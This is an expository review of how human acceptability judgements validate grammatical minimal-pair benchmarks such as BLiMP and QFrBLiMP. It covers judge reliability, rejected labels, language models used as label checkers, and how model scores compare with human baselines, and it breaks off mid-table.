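A low split-half correlation is thus no reason to distrust a benchmark's labels. Researchers who want graded data should include contrasts of different strengths, because adding judges is an expensive way to measure small differences between pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

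### Fifty judges per pair in Romanian

For the Romanian benchmark BLiMP-RO, Popa and colleagues wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena, with a median sentence length of six words. They had a large panel of 50 to 56 people judge each pair.

With so many judges, the majorities are very stable, and the ranking of the pairs should be fairly reliable too. The study's accuracy and agreement figures imply a correlation of about 0.1 between two people's judgements of the same pair, as calculated earlier. BLiMP's split-half figure implies almost the same value for a single judge (0.10), and the *QFrBLiMP* figure implies 0.12. With a correlation of 0.1, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.85 for 53 judges.

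The study allows a direct check because it showed 15 pairs to two separate groups. Support in the two groups correlated at 0.61 across ten pairs about clitic doubling and at 0.94 across five pairs about nouns derived from verbs. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few pairs. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about zero to 0.90 for the first set and 0.34 to nearly 1 for the second. Both results are therefore compatible with 0.85 and with each other.

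A correlation also does not reflect any difference in overall level, such as the gap of about four percentage points between the two groups' accuracy on the clitic pairs. A researcher who repeats a study should therefore report both the correlation and the two averages.

The Romanian participants were university students who took part for a bonus in a language or linguistics course. Their median age was 20, and 206 of the 260 were women. Students of similar age and education probably agree with each other more than a random sample of Romanian speakers would, and they may have been more careful than people recruited through a paid platform. Popa and colleagues kept every session, including four whose participants did not report Romanian as a first language, so strict exclusions can't explain the high agreement. Another class of students should give similar results, but a paid crowd of more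 varied ages and regions could need more judges to reach the same precision.

### Giving more judges to the doubtful pairs

When researchers use judges to check labels, the number of judges mostly affects how many good pairs they reject by mistake. Tang and Qu shuffled BLiMP's judges 1,000 times. Each time, they used the first one, three or five judges of each pair as a small panel and compared the panel's majority with the majority of the remaining 14 to 16 judges. A label counts as rejected if at most half of these remaining judges choose the labelled sentence.

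| Panel | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Rejected labels the panel finds | Panel's rejections that the remaining judges share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| 3 judges | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| 5 judges | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |

Going from one judge to five doubles the share of rejections that the remaining judges confirm, but two in three rejections are still false alarms. The larger panel doesn't find more of the labels that the remaining judges reject, probably because many of the pairs with these labels divide speakers almost evenly, so a panel of either size sides with the label about half the time. The pattern is the same in *QFrBLiMP*, where panels of every size found about half of the rejected labels, while the confirmed share of their rejections rose from 22% to 43% as the panels grew.

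A researcher can save money by adding judges only where the first votes are split. Suppose a sample contains 950 good pairs, on which judges choose the label 95% of the time, and 50 faulty pairs, on which they choose it 40% of the time. Five judges see each pair, and any pair without a unanimous vote for the label gets 15 more. About 215 good pairs and nearly all 50 faulty ones go on to the second round. The study needs about 9,000 judgements, compared with 20,000 if every pair had 20 judges. Even with 20 judges, about 13% of the faulty pairs will have a majority for the label, so a third round is worthwhile for the pairs with the closest votes.

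The overall accuracy should then come only from the first five judgements of each pair. Averaging the final support values would overstate it, because a pair that happens to start with five matching votes keeps a perfect score. For the good pairs in this example, the average would be 98% instead of 95%.

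## Pairs whose labels speakers reject, and whether models can find them

Some labels don't get a majority no matter how many judges vote. Under Tang and Qu's rule, a label needs the votes of more than half the judges. By that rule, judges rejected the labels of 19 of the 348 BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the 1,693 pairs (6.6%) in *QFrBLiMP*, the Quebec French benchmark. A benchmark's author has to find out why speakers disagree with a label before deciding what to do with the pair.

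### Why speakers reject a label

One of the 19 BLiMP pairs contrasts two adjectives:

- James is pleasant to flee from.
- James is apt to flee from.

BLiMP labels the sentence with "pleasant" acceptable because James can be the person someone flees from, just as he can be the person someone talks to in "James is easy to talk to". With "apt", James has to be the one fleeing, which leaves "from" without an object. The judges split evenly between the two sentences. The one with "pleasant" is grammatical but strange, since few people would call fleeing pleasant. The one with "apt" reads well until the last word, and a hurried reader may not notice the stray "from". A different verb would probably fix the pair, since "James is pleasant to talk to" is clearly better than "James is apt to talk to".

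An even split in *QFrBLiMP* probably has another cause. The labelled sentence begins "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" (the majority of Pierre's friends are organizing a party), with a plural verb. Its partner differs only in using the singular "organise". French speakers use both, so changing the other words wouldn't help.

Two groups with firm but opposite preferences can also produce an even vote. Researchers can check for this if the data include several pairs of the same type and record who cast each vote. In a dialect split, each person should choose the same variant nearly every time, whereas if everyone uses both variants, individuals will switch between them.

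In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) had 111 speakers of American English rate 100 published example sentences from 1 to 7. Each row of the table shows an example whose average rating contradicts the judgment of the linguist who published it.

| Sentence | Linguist's verdict | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are a cat and a dog in the yard. | Unacceptable | 4.54 | 2.31 |
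| Mugsy Boags wasn't very tall a basketball player. | Acceptable | 3.32 | 2.18 |
| October 1st, he came back. | Unacceptable | 5.74 | 1.31 |
| John is much taller than Mary than Bill is. | Acceptable | 2.50 | 1.72 |

If half the participants had answered 1 and half 7, the standard deviation would be 3, so the value of 2.31 for the first sentence means that people disagreed strongly. School grammar requires "are" before two animals, but many people say "There's a cat and a dog", so some participants may have followed the rule and others the way they speak. The ratings for "October 1st, he came back" vary much less. Most people found it fine, unlike the linguist.

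Juzek and Häussler quote the linguist William Snyder, who warns that adding participants to averages like these reduces the noise in individual judgements but can also mix people whose grammars systematically differ.

Some faults are clerical. Tang and Qu found 18 pairs of identical sentences in the released *QFrBLiMP* data, so no judge could have picked the better one. The columns for acceptable and unacceptable sentences were also swapped, as a note in the authors' code explains. Anyone who missed the note would conclude that judges matched the labels only 14% of the time.

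Careless answers matter mostly for pairs that were already close.

### Asking judges for their reasons

Interviews might show which of these causes is at work, which votes alone can't do. Carson Schütze held structured interviews about sentences on which the crowd and the linguists had disagreed in the study by Sprouse and colleagues. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) reports that he found neither side was wrong about at least some of these sentences, because the linguist had described the sentence's structure while the participants had responded to something outside that description.

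Schütze therefore recommends asking participants to explain their ratings. Their answers can show which meaning they had in mind, or that they didn't know a word. *A critical look at partial acceptability in English and Polish* (Żychliński, 2021) concludes from Schütze's work that judgements are not more reliable merely because they come from an experiment.

A benchmark author could add a comprehension question for the few pairs whose labels judges reject, with little extra work. After participants vote on "James is pleasant to flee from", the author could ask them who is fleeing. Participants who answer "James" have misread the sentence, so their votes are weak evidence about its grammar.

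Asking people directly about grammar is less promising. In the 2019 experiment, each participant rated 30 sentences for acceptability and 30 others for grammatical soundness alone. The full set included some sentences on which the crowd and linguists had disagreed. People were more lenient about certain agreement errors when rating acceptability, and slightly more lenient about sentences with several nested clauses when rating grammar. But the two sets of ratings were consistent with a single underlying scale. Untrained speakers may therefore be unable to judge a sentence's structure separately from how it sounds, even when told to.

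### Do pairs flatter the linguist?

Juzek and Häussler argue that testing sentences in pairs makes linguists' judgements look more accurate than they are. They took 100 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* articles by native speakers of American English, who had starred 50 as unacceptable and left 50 unmarked. Participants rated each sentence on its own, and for 20 sentences the average rating fell on the wrong side of the scale's midpoint (15 after conversion to z-scores).

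The researchers then counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "unacceptable" and 5 to 7 as "acceptable", leaving out the 4s. Agreement with the linguists, measured by kappa, was 0.457. Because half the sentences were starred, about 73% of the ratings matched the linguist's verdict, compared with 50% for guessing. Sprouse and colleagues had found 95% agreement for pairs from the same journal and years.

A linguist starred the sentence "I read something yesterday John had recommended" on the theory that it needs "that" before "John", but its average rating was 6.08 out of 7. If most people slightly prefer the version with "that", the forced-choice result will match the linguist's judgement without showing that speakers also rate the starred sentence highly.

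Juzek and Häussler add that linguists also compare sentences across examples and articles, not only within pairs, and that many published examples have no unacceptable partner. Of the 2,619 ordinary acceptability judgements Juzek and Häussler collected from the journal, 1,501 were for unmarked sentences and only 965 were for starred ones.

The main reply is that a rating of a single sentence reflects grammar together with everything else that affects people's impressions. Readers may have disliked "John is much taller than Mary than Bill is" because it seems complete after "Mary". Juzek and Häussler tried to exclude such misleading sentences from their sample, but a reviewer pointed out that they had missed this one. In a well-matched pair, both sentences have the same difficulty, so it cancels out when people compare them.

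A related worry is that linguists unconsciously judge in favour of their own theories. In *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, Gross describes Jon Sprouse's argument that such bias might show up as reversed contrasts, where ordinary speakers prefer the sentence the linguist marked as worse. Only about 1–2% of the contrasts in the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample were reversed. This is good evidence against severe bias, but a linguist who only exaggerated a small difference would not cause a reversal.

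The reply is convincing for a benchmark that scores models on pairs, because the label means only that one sentence is better than the other. Juzek and Häussler's objection applies fully when someone takes the sentences out of their pairs, for instance to train a program that classifies single sentences as grammatical or not.

The high agreement for English may also not hold for other languages, where fewer colleagues and reviewers can check a linguist's judgements before publication. Linzen and Oseki (2018) tested published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they found questionable, and about half failed to replicate. This shows that doubtful judgements do get published, but it doesn't give an error rate for those languages because they deliberately chose doubtful cases.

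### Twelve trained judges in Quebec

*QFrBLiMP* takes its labels from an online guide by the Office québécois de la langue française, a public body that advises on correct French. The guide shows recommended usage in green and errors in red. The researchers went through all 2,667 of its articles and arranged the examples by hand into pairs covering 20 phenomena. The labels therefore reflect what the Office recommends, which can differ from what people in Quebec say.

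The twelve students who judged every pair had more preparation than crowd workers usually get. They attended a meeting about the task and judged 15 practice pairs. At a second meeting, the researchers gave them feedback and told them which phenomena to be careful with. The students could spend up to five minutes on a pair, but none needed more than 20 hours in total, an average of at most about 41 seconds per pair.

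The students had to choose the sentence they found "bien écrite" (well written). The average support was 0.86. The feedback and the wording should have pushed the students towards the official labels. Untrained speakers asked which sentence sounds more natural would therefore probably have rejected more than 112 of those labels.

The students agreed most about the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, where 96.1% of votes matched the majority. These endings sound the same, so the students must have relied on a spelling rule they learned at school. They agreed least (69.8%) about "orphan" prepositions, which stand without their object, as in the English "the girl I'm going out with". Such sentences are common in informal Quebec French but not in careful writing, so a student unsure which standard to apply could reasonably have chosen either sentence.

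These percentages measure agreement with the other judges rather than with the label. If 4 of 12 students choose the labelled sentence, its support is 33%, but 67% of the votes match the majority. A pair can therefore have a high percentage even when most judges reject its label, so readers looking for faulty labels need the support values.

### What each remedy does to later scores

An author can delete a pair with a rejected label, reverse the label, or keep the pair. Tang and Qu scored ten openly available models on both benchmarks, which makes it possible to calculate how each choice affects their average accuracy:

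| What happens to pairs with rejected labels | BLiMP | *QFrBLiMP* |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them with the original labels | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| Reverse the labels | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Delete them | 80.2% | 84.4% |

Reversing the labels changes little because the models were nearly as divided as the judges. They preferred the sentence labelled acceptable in 41% of these BLiMP pairs and 47% of the French ones.

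Reversing a label makes sense if the author made a mistake. It doesn't help when speakers use both variants, because the new label is as arbitrary as the old one, and a tied vote gives no reason to prefer either. It is also risky when the vote is close. If 55% of all speakers prefer the labelled sentence, a majority of twelve judges will still choose its partner about 26% of the time.

Deleting these pairs is safer, but it raises the human baseline as well as the models' scores. If an average of 40% of judges chose the labelled sentence in the 112 French pairs, deleting them would raise individual accuracy from 86% to about 89%. Majority agreement with the labels would automatically become 100%, so measuring it would require votes from new judges.

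Deleting the whole paradigm is right when the contrast itself is in doubt. If only the template's choice of words is at fault, deletion discards a valid contrast that the author could keep by choosing a few better verbs. Deletion also reduces how much grammar the benchmark covers. Without its two most disputed phenomena, *QFrBLiMP* would lose only 7% of its pairs but all its evidence about orphan prepositions and about one type of clause with *dont* ("of which").

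The remaining option is to keep every pair and publish how many speakers support its label. Linguists can put a percentage sign before a sentence that only some speakers accept, but Żychliński finds that they rarely do. One article reports in its text that 3 of 10 speakers rejected an example, but prints the example without any mark. A reader who copied only the example would assume that it was undisputed.

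With published support values, a researcher can report a model's score on all pairs and again on those with support of at least 0.75. The second score would exclude 50 of the 348 BLiMP pairs and 255 of the 1,693 French pairs. This seems the best default because each researcher can decide how much disagreement is too much. Pairs with clerical errors should still be removed.

### Models in place of judges

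All these remedies require human votes, which cost money and can be hard to get. Tang and Qu tested whether large language models could replace the human voters, using the BLiMP and *QFrBLiMP* votes and the models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna.

Each of the three models checked every pair in two ways. In the first, it chose between the two sentences, as the human judges did, and flagged the pair if it picked the one labelled unacceptable. In the second, it rated sentences individually from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair always in different batches, and flagged the pair if the sentence labelled acceptable didn't get the higher rating. This gave six checkers, and the majority of the three models' forced choices served as a seventh.

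Tang and Qu compared these checkers with the panels of one, three and five people described in the last section, scoring both models and panels against the remaining judges. The table gives the results for BLiMP.

| Checker | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Rejected labels found | Flags that the remaining judges confirm | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% | 0.24 |
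| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Gemini, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Claude, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 26% | 0.22 |
| GPT, choosing | 93.7% | 17% | 21% | 0.19 |
| Majority of the three models, choosing | 94.9% | 11% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Claude, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% | 0.21 |
| GPT, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% | 0.15 |

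F1 combines the two middle columns and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × found × confirmed ÷ (found + confirmed)

Models that chose between the sentences agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet they found far fewer rejected labels than one person. This is possible because most labels are right. A program that always followed the label would agree with the majority on about 95% of BLiMP pairs and find no rejected labels. The models came close to doing that, since their majority vote flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, although judges had rejected 5.5% of the labels.

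When models rated sentences one at a time, they found more of the labels that speakers reject, but they also raised many false alarms. Across the two benchmarks, they flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs whose labels at least three quarters of judges supported.

On the French pairs, models that chose between sentences did better, finding 38% to 46% of the rejected labels, compared with 50% for one person. The majority vote of the three models had the best model F1, 0.37, compared with 0.41 for three people. By this measure, no model or group of models outperformed one human judge on either benchmark.

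Tang and Qu later showed the models which sentence carried the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree. The models found 28% to 40% of the rejected BLiMP labels, but with so many false alarms that even the best model did only about as well as one person.

### A weak result on the registered test

Tang and Qu registered their tests before seeing the outputs. They had limited the comparison with people to BLiMP because the French votes fell just short of their reliability threshold. They registered the claim that even the best model would do worse than three people, with a confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero.

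The best model's F1 was 0.077 lower than that of three people, but the interval for the difference ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher. With only 19 rejected labels, finding two more or two fewer changes the share found by about 10 percentage points. Under the study's rules, the result counted as a "weak pass". The results suggest, but don't establish, that three people are better than the best of these models.

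There is stronger evidence that models miss labels people find doubtful. When Tang and Qu also counted pairs with support below 0.75, every model that chose between sentences, as well as the models' majority vote, did worse than three people on both benchmarks, with intervals that excluded zero.

### Why deleting flagged pairs makes the test easier

Random mistakes by a checker would do little harm to a benchmark beyond making it smaller. Tang and Qu's more important experiment tested whether the mistakes were random. They scored ten models, all small by current standards, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Their main filter was Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 on BLiMP.

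The first analysis covered only pairs whose labels people supported, so faulty labels could not explain the result. On these pairs, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower when Gemini had flagged the pair than when it had accepted it (interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was also lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a checker. The gap comes mostly from French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs, but BLiMP alone showed a gap of 15.7 points.

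Deleting hard pairs raises the average:

rise in accuracy = share of pairs deleted × (accuracy on the pairs kept − accuracy on the pairs deleted)

In *QFrBLiMP*, Gemini's filter would delete 426 of 1,693 pairs, or 25%. The ten models got 64% of those pairs right, so deleting them would raise the models' average accuracy from 81.9% to 87.8%. Across both benchmarks, filtering raised scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random did.

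The French filter removed 85 of the 112 pairs whose labels people rejected, but it also removed 341 pairs whose labels people supported. Deleting only the rejected pairs would have raised average accuracy to 84.4%, so the filter made the models look 3.4 points better than human checking would have. On BLiMP, where Gemini flagged only 31 pairs, the two methods gave the same average.

Filtering hardly changed the models' ranking, with at most two of the 45 pairs of models swapping places. A researcher could therefore use the filtered benchmark to find out which of these models is best, but not to measure how much grammar a model gets wrong.

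Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text. One French pair differs only in the word for an artist's materials, "matériaux" or "médiums". Eleven of the twelve students chose "matériaux", in agreement with the label. All seven checkers flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums". If an author deleted the pair, the benchmark would lose a difference between models and people.

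This difference is less clearly a failure of grammar. Both sentences are well formed, and asking the students which was well written may have reminded them of official advice about vocabulary. Gemini's filter, by contrast, used ratings of how acceptable each sentence was in French. Some of the French gap may come from these different questions, but not all of it can, because models that had to choose the well-written sentence, as the students did, flagged even harder pairs, and the English pairs show a gap too.

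Another possibility is that any checker tends to flag hard pairs, which Tang and Qu found to be partly true. Pairs flagged by a single person were 13.7 points harder for the tested models than the rest, and pairs flagged by three people were 21.7 points harder. The gap for Gemini's ratings was 19.5 points, so much of it would also appear with a human checker. Models that chose between sentences flagged about as many pairs as three people but had larger gaps, of 27.5 to 30.4 points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

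### The Dutch replication

Tang and Qu then repeated the test on 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL, the Dutch benchmark, with the same filter, tested models and criteria. People had rated the Dutch sentences one at a time rather than in pairs, so Tang and Qu defined support as the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the labelled sentence is higher than a randomly chosen rating of its partner, after correcting for how each person used the scale.

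The main result held. Pairs where people supported Gemini's flag were 13.4 points harder for the ten models (interval 5.4 to 21.1). Filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. The rise was smaller than before because Gemini flagged only 69 pairs, and people supported 50 of those flags.

Evidence of a bias specific to models was weaker in Dutch. All seven checkers flagged harder pairs than a single human rater did, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. Average accuracy was again almost the same whether the deleted pairs were those Gemini flagged or those people rejected. Model filtering therefore has a large advantage over human filtering only in Quebec French, the only one of the three benchmarks whose labels come from official usage advice.

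These results don't show how much filtering would raise the scores of the largest current models. Those models make fewer mistakes on such pairs, which leaves less room for the average to rise, but their remaining mistakes may be even more concentrated in the flagged pairs. Of the ten models tested, DeepSeek-7B had the smallest gap, but it was guessing on the French pairs and so had few preferences that a checker could share.

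### The case for model annotators

The argument for using models is based on their performance in other kinds of annotation. Tang and Qu cite a 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT labelled texts better than crowd workers did. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and colleagues found that models matched the intended labels of English grammar items more often than people did, and argued that many human "errors" reflect real variation in what people accept. Models are also cheap and quick, and they don't get bored as people can when judging many pairs.

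In 2025, Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test as a way to justify replacing human annotators with a model. The test measures whether the model agrees with a group of annotators at least as well as a member of the group agrees with the rest. This is a sensible standard when the aim is to reproduce the group's usual answer.

Whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is the wrong standard for finding faulty labels. In BLiMP, a program that always picked the labelled sentence would match a randomly chosen judge 88.6% of the time, which is the individual accuracy of the judges. Two judges of the same pair match each other only about 82% of the time, allowing for some pairs being clearer than others. The program would therefore exceed human agreement without ever finding a label that speakers reject. The same reasoning applies to Hu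 and colleagues' result, because a model that follows the intended labels more closely can reveal less about where speakers depart from them.

Better models or instructions might change this. There are stronger models than the three Tang and Qu tested, and they gave those three no worked examples and did not have them reason step by step. A model that could predict how a vote would split, instead of choosing a sentence itself, would be far more useful for checking labels.

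The method also saves the least money in the languages where it has been tested. BLiMP's 6,700 human judgements cost about $335 before fees. Using models would save far more for languages with few speakers online, but models have usually been trained on much less text in such languages, and Tang and Qu tested only English, French and Dutch.

Models can still reduce the work if people make the final decision, and Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. For *QFrBLiMP*, having twelve people judge each of the 426 pairs that Gemini flagged would have taken 5,112 judgements instead of 20,316, and would have covered 85 of the 112 pairs with rejected labels. On BLiMP, the same filter would have sent judges only 8 of the 19 pairs with rejected labels. An author who relies on such a filter should therefore have people judge a random sample of the pairs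 it did not flag, to estimate how many bad labels it missed.

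## Comparing a model's score with the human figure

GPT-2 scored highest of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested on BLiMP. It assigned a higher probability to the sentence labelled acceptable in 81.5% of pairs, whereas people chose that sentence in 88.6% of individual judgements. The gap varied widely across the twelve grammatical phenomena, and GPT-2 scored higher than people on three of them. The table shows those three and four others.

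| Phenomenon | Sentence labelled unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
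| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Island effects | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |

The three leads are too small to be reliable. Ellipsis and anaphor agreement have two paradigms each, so each human figure comes from about 200 judgements of ten pairs. With the within-pair correlation of 0.1 estimated earlier, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for ellipsis, 4 for anaphor agreement, and 3 for determiner–noun agreement, which has eight paradigms. GPT-2's overall deficit of 7 points is real, because the margin on the overall human figure is only slightly more than 1 point.

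A model can also score well on a phenomenon without having learned the rule. Some BLiMP paradigms test whether a clause has a gap where it should, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" supplies the object of "find". All the models did fairly well when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but they failed when it had a gap it shouldn't, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model that had learned how "what" and "that" differ should do well on both.

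### Scores in 2026

Scores based on whole-sentence probabilities have changed little since 2020. White and Arase tested seven base models (models trained only to predict text), including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 4 31B. They averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP.

Some models trained on far less text do better. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the challenge's best model on BLiMP, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-BERT also learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and models trained that way tend to do better on BLiMP.

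Asking a model to choose gives a very different result. When Tang and Qu gave three current models the same instruction that BLiMP's human judges received, the models' majority vote matched the label on 98.3% of 348 pairs.

White and Arase compared scoring methods on the same models, using their rebuilt BLiMP pairs with common, rare and very rare words. One compares the probabilities of the bare sentences. Another does the same after putting "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence. The last prompts the model about each sentence separately and counts the pair as correct if "Yes" is more probable for the good one.

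| Model | Bare sentence | With introduction | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |

Instruction-tuned models are further trained to follow requests. White and Arase suggest that the probability such a model gives a bare sentence partly reflects what it has learned about dialogue. That would explain how the same Gemma model can score barely above chance by one method and about as well as people by another. But the yes/no method fails for the small Gemma model, so neither method is always fairer. It is hard to interpret a score without knowing how it was obtained.

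Comparing scores across benchmarks for different languages requires even more care. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that its French-only model scored 85.97% on *QFrBLiMP*, higher than the best models in the 2026 BabyLM multilingual track scored in their own languages.

| Language | Model's score | Individual human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec French | 85.97% | 86% |
| English | 80.75% | 88.6% |
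| Chinese | 78.60% | 94.6% |

The French model matches the human figure for French, while the Chinese model is 16 points below the human figure for Chinese. This doesn't show that French models have learned more grammar, because the human figures differ too. The French labels, for instance, follow official usage advice that many speakers ignore, and a low human figure is easier for a model to match.

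An average can also hide large gaps between model and human scores, in both directions. Judging by the published scores on *QFrBLiMP*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B beat the human baseline on 11 of 20 phenomena and tied on one. On another phenomenon, it scored 41%, while people scored 84%.

### What it means to beat the human figure

A model that scores above the human figure agrees with the labels more often than individual people do. This doesn't make it a better judge of the language, because the benchmark's author chose the labels, and speakers' judgments are the evidence for whether they are correct. If some labels are wrong, a model with a perfect score has reproduced those errors.

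In the data that Tang and Qu used, most judges agreed with the label on only 329 of the 348 pairs. The three models' majority vote matched the label on about 342, so it must have matched on at least 13 pairs where most judges did not.

Another problem with public benchmarks is that a recent model may have been trained on them. BLiMP's sentences and labels, for example, have been online for years. People hired for a baseline have almost certainly never seen them.

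The choice of human figure can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-BERT's 86% is less than 3 points below individual human accuracy but 10 points below majority agreement (96.4%). Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority figure may be the more accurate baseline, partly because people judged only 335 pairs while each model is tested on 67,000. That reason is weak because a random sample of pairs makes the human figure less precise, not systematically too low.

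A better reason is that a tired participant may click the wrong sentence despite knowing which one is better, and a majority vote removes most such mistakes. If 6% of the judgements behind BLiMP's human figure of 88.6% were random, then by the earlier formula for random clicks, people would have matched the label 91.1% of the time when they were paying attention. A model that scored 90% would be above the measured human figure but below the corrected one.

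Individual accuracy is the right comparison for finding out how a typical person would do on the test, but majority agreement is better for judging whether a model has learned the contrasts that speakers share.

### The dispute in PNAS

Two papers in *PNAS* reached opposite conclusions about the same 80 sentences. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The test set had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight phenomena, and each model judged every sentence ten times.

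| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0% | 75% |

Since half the sentences were grammatical, a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The second model came close, as its two percentages imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer.

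80 native speakers on Prolific answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. They were much more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, but the difference on grammatical ones was not significant. Unlike the models, people also became more accurate as the sentences were repeated.

The design probably helped the human participants. Each person saw ten sentences testing a single phenomenon, ten times each, plus two attention checks, five times each, so the contrast would have been hard to miss after a few rounds. Dentella and colleagues also removed 14 people who got any attention check wrong. Someone who gets 97% of such trials right would fail that rule about a quarter of the time. But neither point could plausibly explain why a model accepts most ungrammatical sentences.

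In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question tests more than grammar, because the answer also depends on whether a model can interpret "grammatically correct" and respond appropriately. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models assigned to the two sentences in each pair. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another.

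People were also less likely to accept a sentence the higher its surprisal under a model was relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. These correlations are strong, but probably in part because the data mix grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model that only distinguished the two groups would produce a sizeable correlation even if its probabilities did not reflect which violations people find worse.

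Hu and colleagues then gave the models the full human instructions, including which letter to answer with. The two GPT-3 models were still near chance, though only the older one kept its bias towards "yes". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the first study hadn't tested, matched that study's labels more often than people did. Some human "errors" looked like real differences between speakers. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study had labelled ungrammatical.

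Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that the retest held people and models to different standards. People had judged sentences one at a time, while the models' probabilities were compared within pairs. They found that the best single probability cut-off for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences sorted only 60% correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. They also pointed out that the 80 sentences had been online before the newer models were tested, and that some answers Hu and colleagues had counted or set aside didn't follow the instructions.

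The cut-off test is a poor measure of grammatical knowledge because a sentence's probability also depends on its message (see the first section). But the complaint about unequal tests is fair. Neither team had people choose between the paired sentences, so the models' near-perfect pair scores have no matching human figure. Having 20 people judge each of the 80 pairs would cost $80 before fees, at BLiMP's rate of five cents a judgement.

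Pairing also hides the bias that the first study found. If a model says "yes" to a good sentence with 95% probability and to its bad partner with 84%, it accepts both but still gets the pair right. Both teams can therefore be correct about the GPT-3 models, which answered the question poorly but usually gave the better sentence a higher probability. The first result is relevant to developers who want a model to proofread text, while the second is more relevant to researchers studying what a model has learned from text.

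The low accuracy was measured in models from 2022 and 2023. Current models do far better when asked for a judgement, but their answers still depend on the wording. Adele Goldberg and colleagues found that GPT-4o can match either untrained speakers' or experts' judgements of grammaticality, depending on how the prompt frames the task. A prompt that asks for an expert's judgement is therefore a poor match for a baseline from untrained speakers.

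### When people get hard sentences wrong

On the centre-embedded sentences, people were right only 47.1% of the time. One ungrammatical example from Dentella and colleagues, about an athlete and a stolen trophy, lacks a verb, as does the earlier sentence about the clerk and the letter when "lost" is removed. A model that rejected every such sentence would score far higher than people but would judge these sentences differently from them.

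Whether human errors should count as noise depends partly on whether people make the same ones. If each of 20 people independently errs on a fifth of the pairs, the majority will almost always be right, so the errors can be treated as noise. But if most people overlook the same missing verb, adding judges will not correct the majority's answer. A model should then make the same mistake if it is meant to imitate human reading, but not if it is meant to represent the rules of English.

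A wrong answer may also be unrelated to the sentence's difficulty. Dentella and colleagues labelled as grammatical a centre-embedded sentence about a child "who the lawnmower had startled", but they note that many sticklers would reject it for using "who" instead of "whom". A "no" could therefore come from someone who followed the clauses as well as from someone who lost track of them.

Rare words cause a different kind of difficulty. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs from twelve BLiMP paradigms. The judges could answer "cannot decide" and give a reason. In eight paradigms chosen because models did worse on them as words became rarer, people had trouble too:

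| | Common words | Very rare words |
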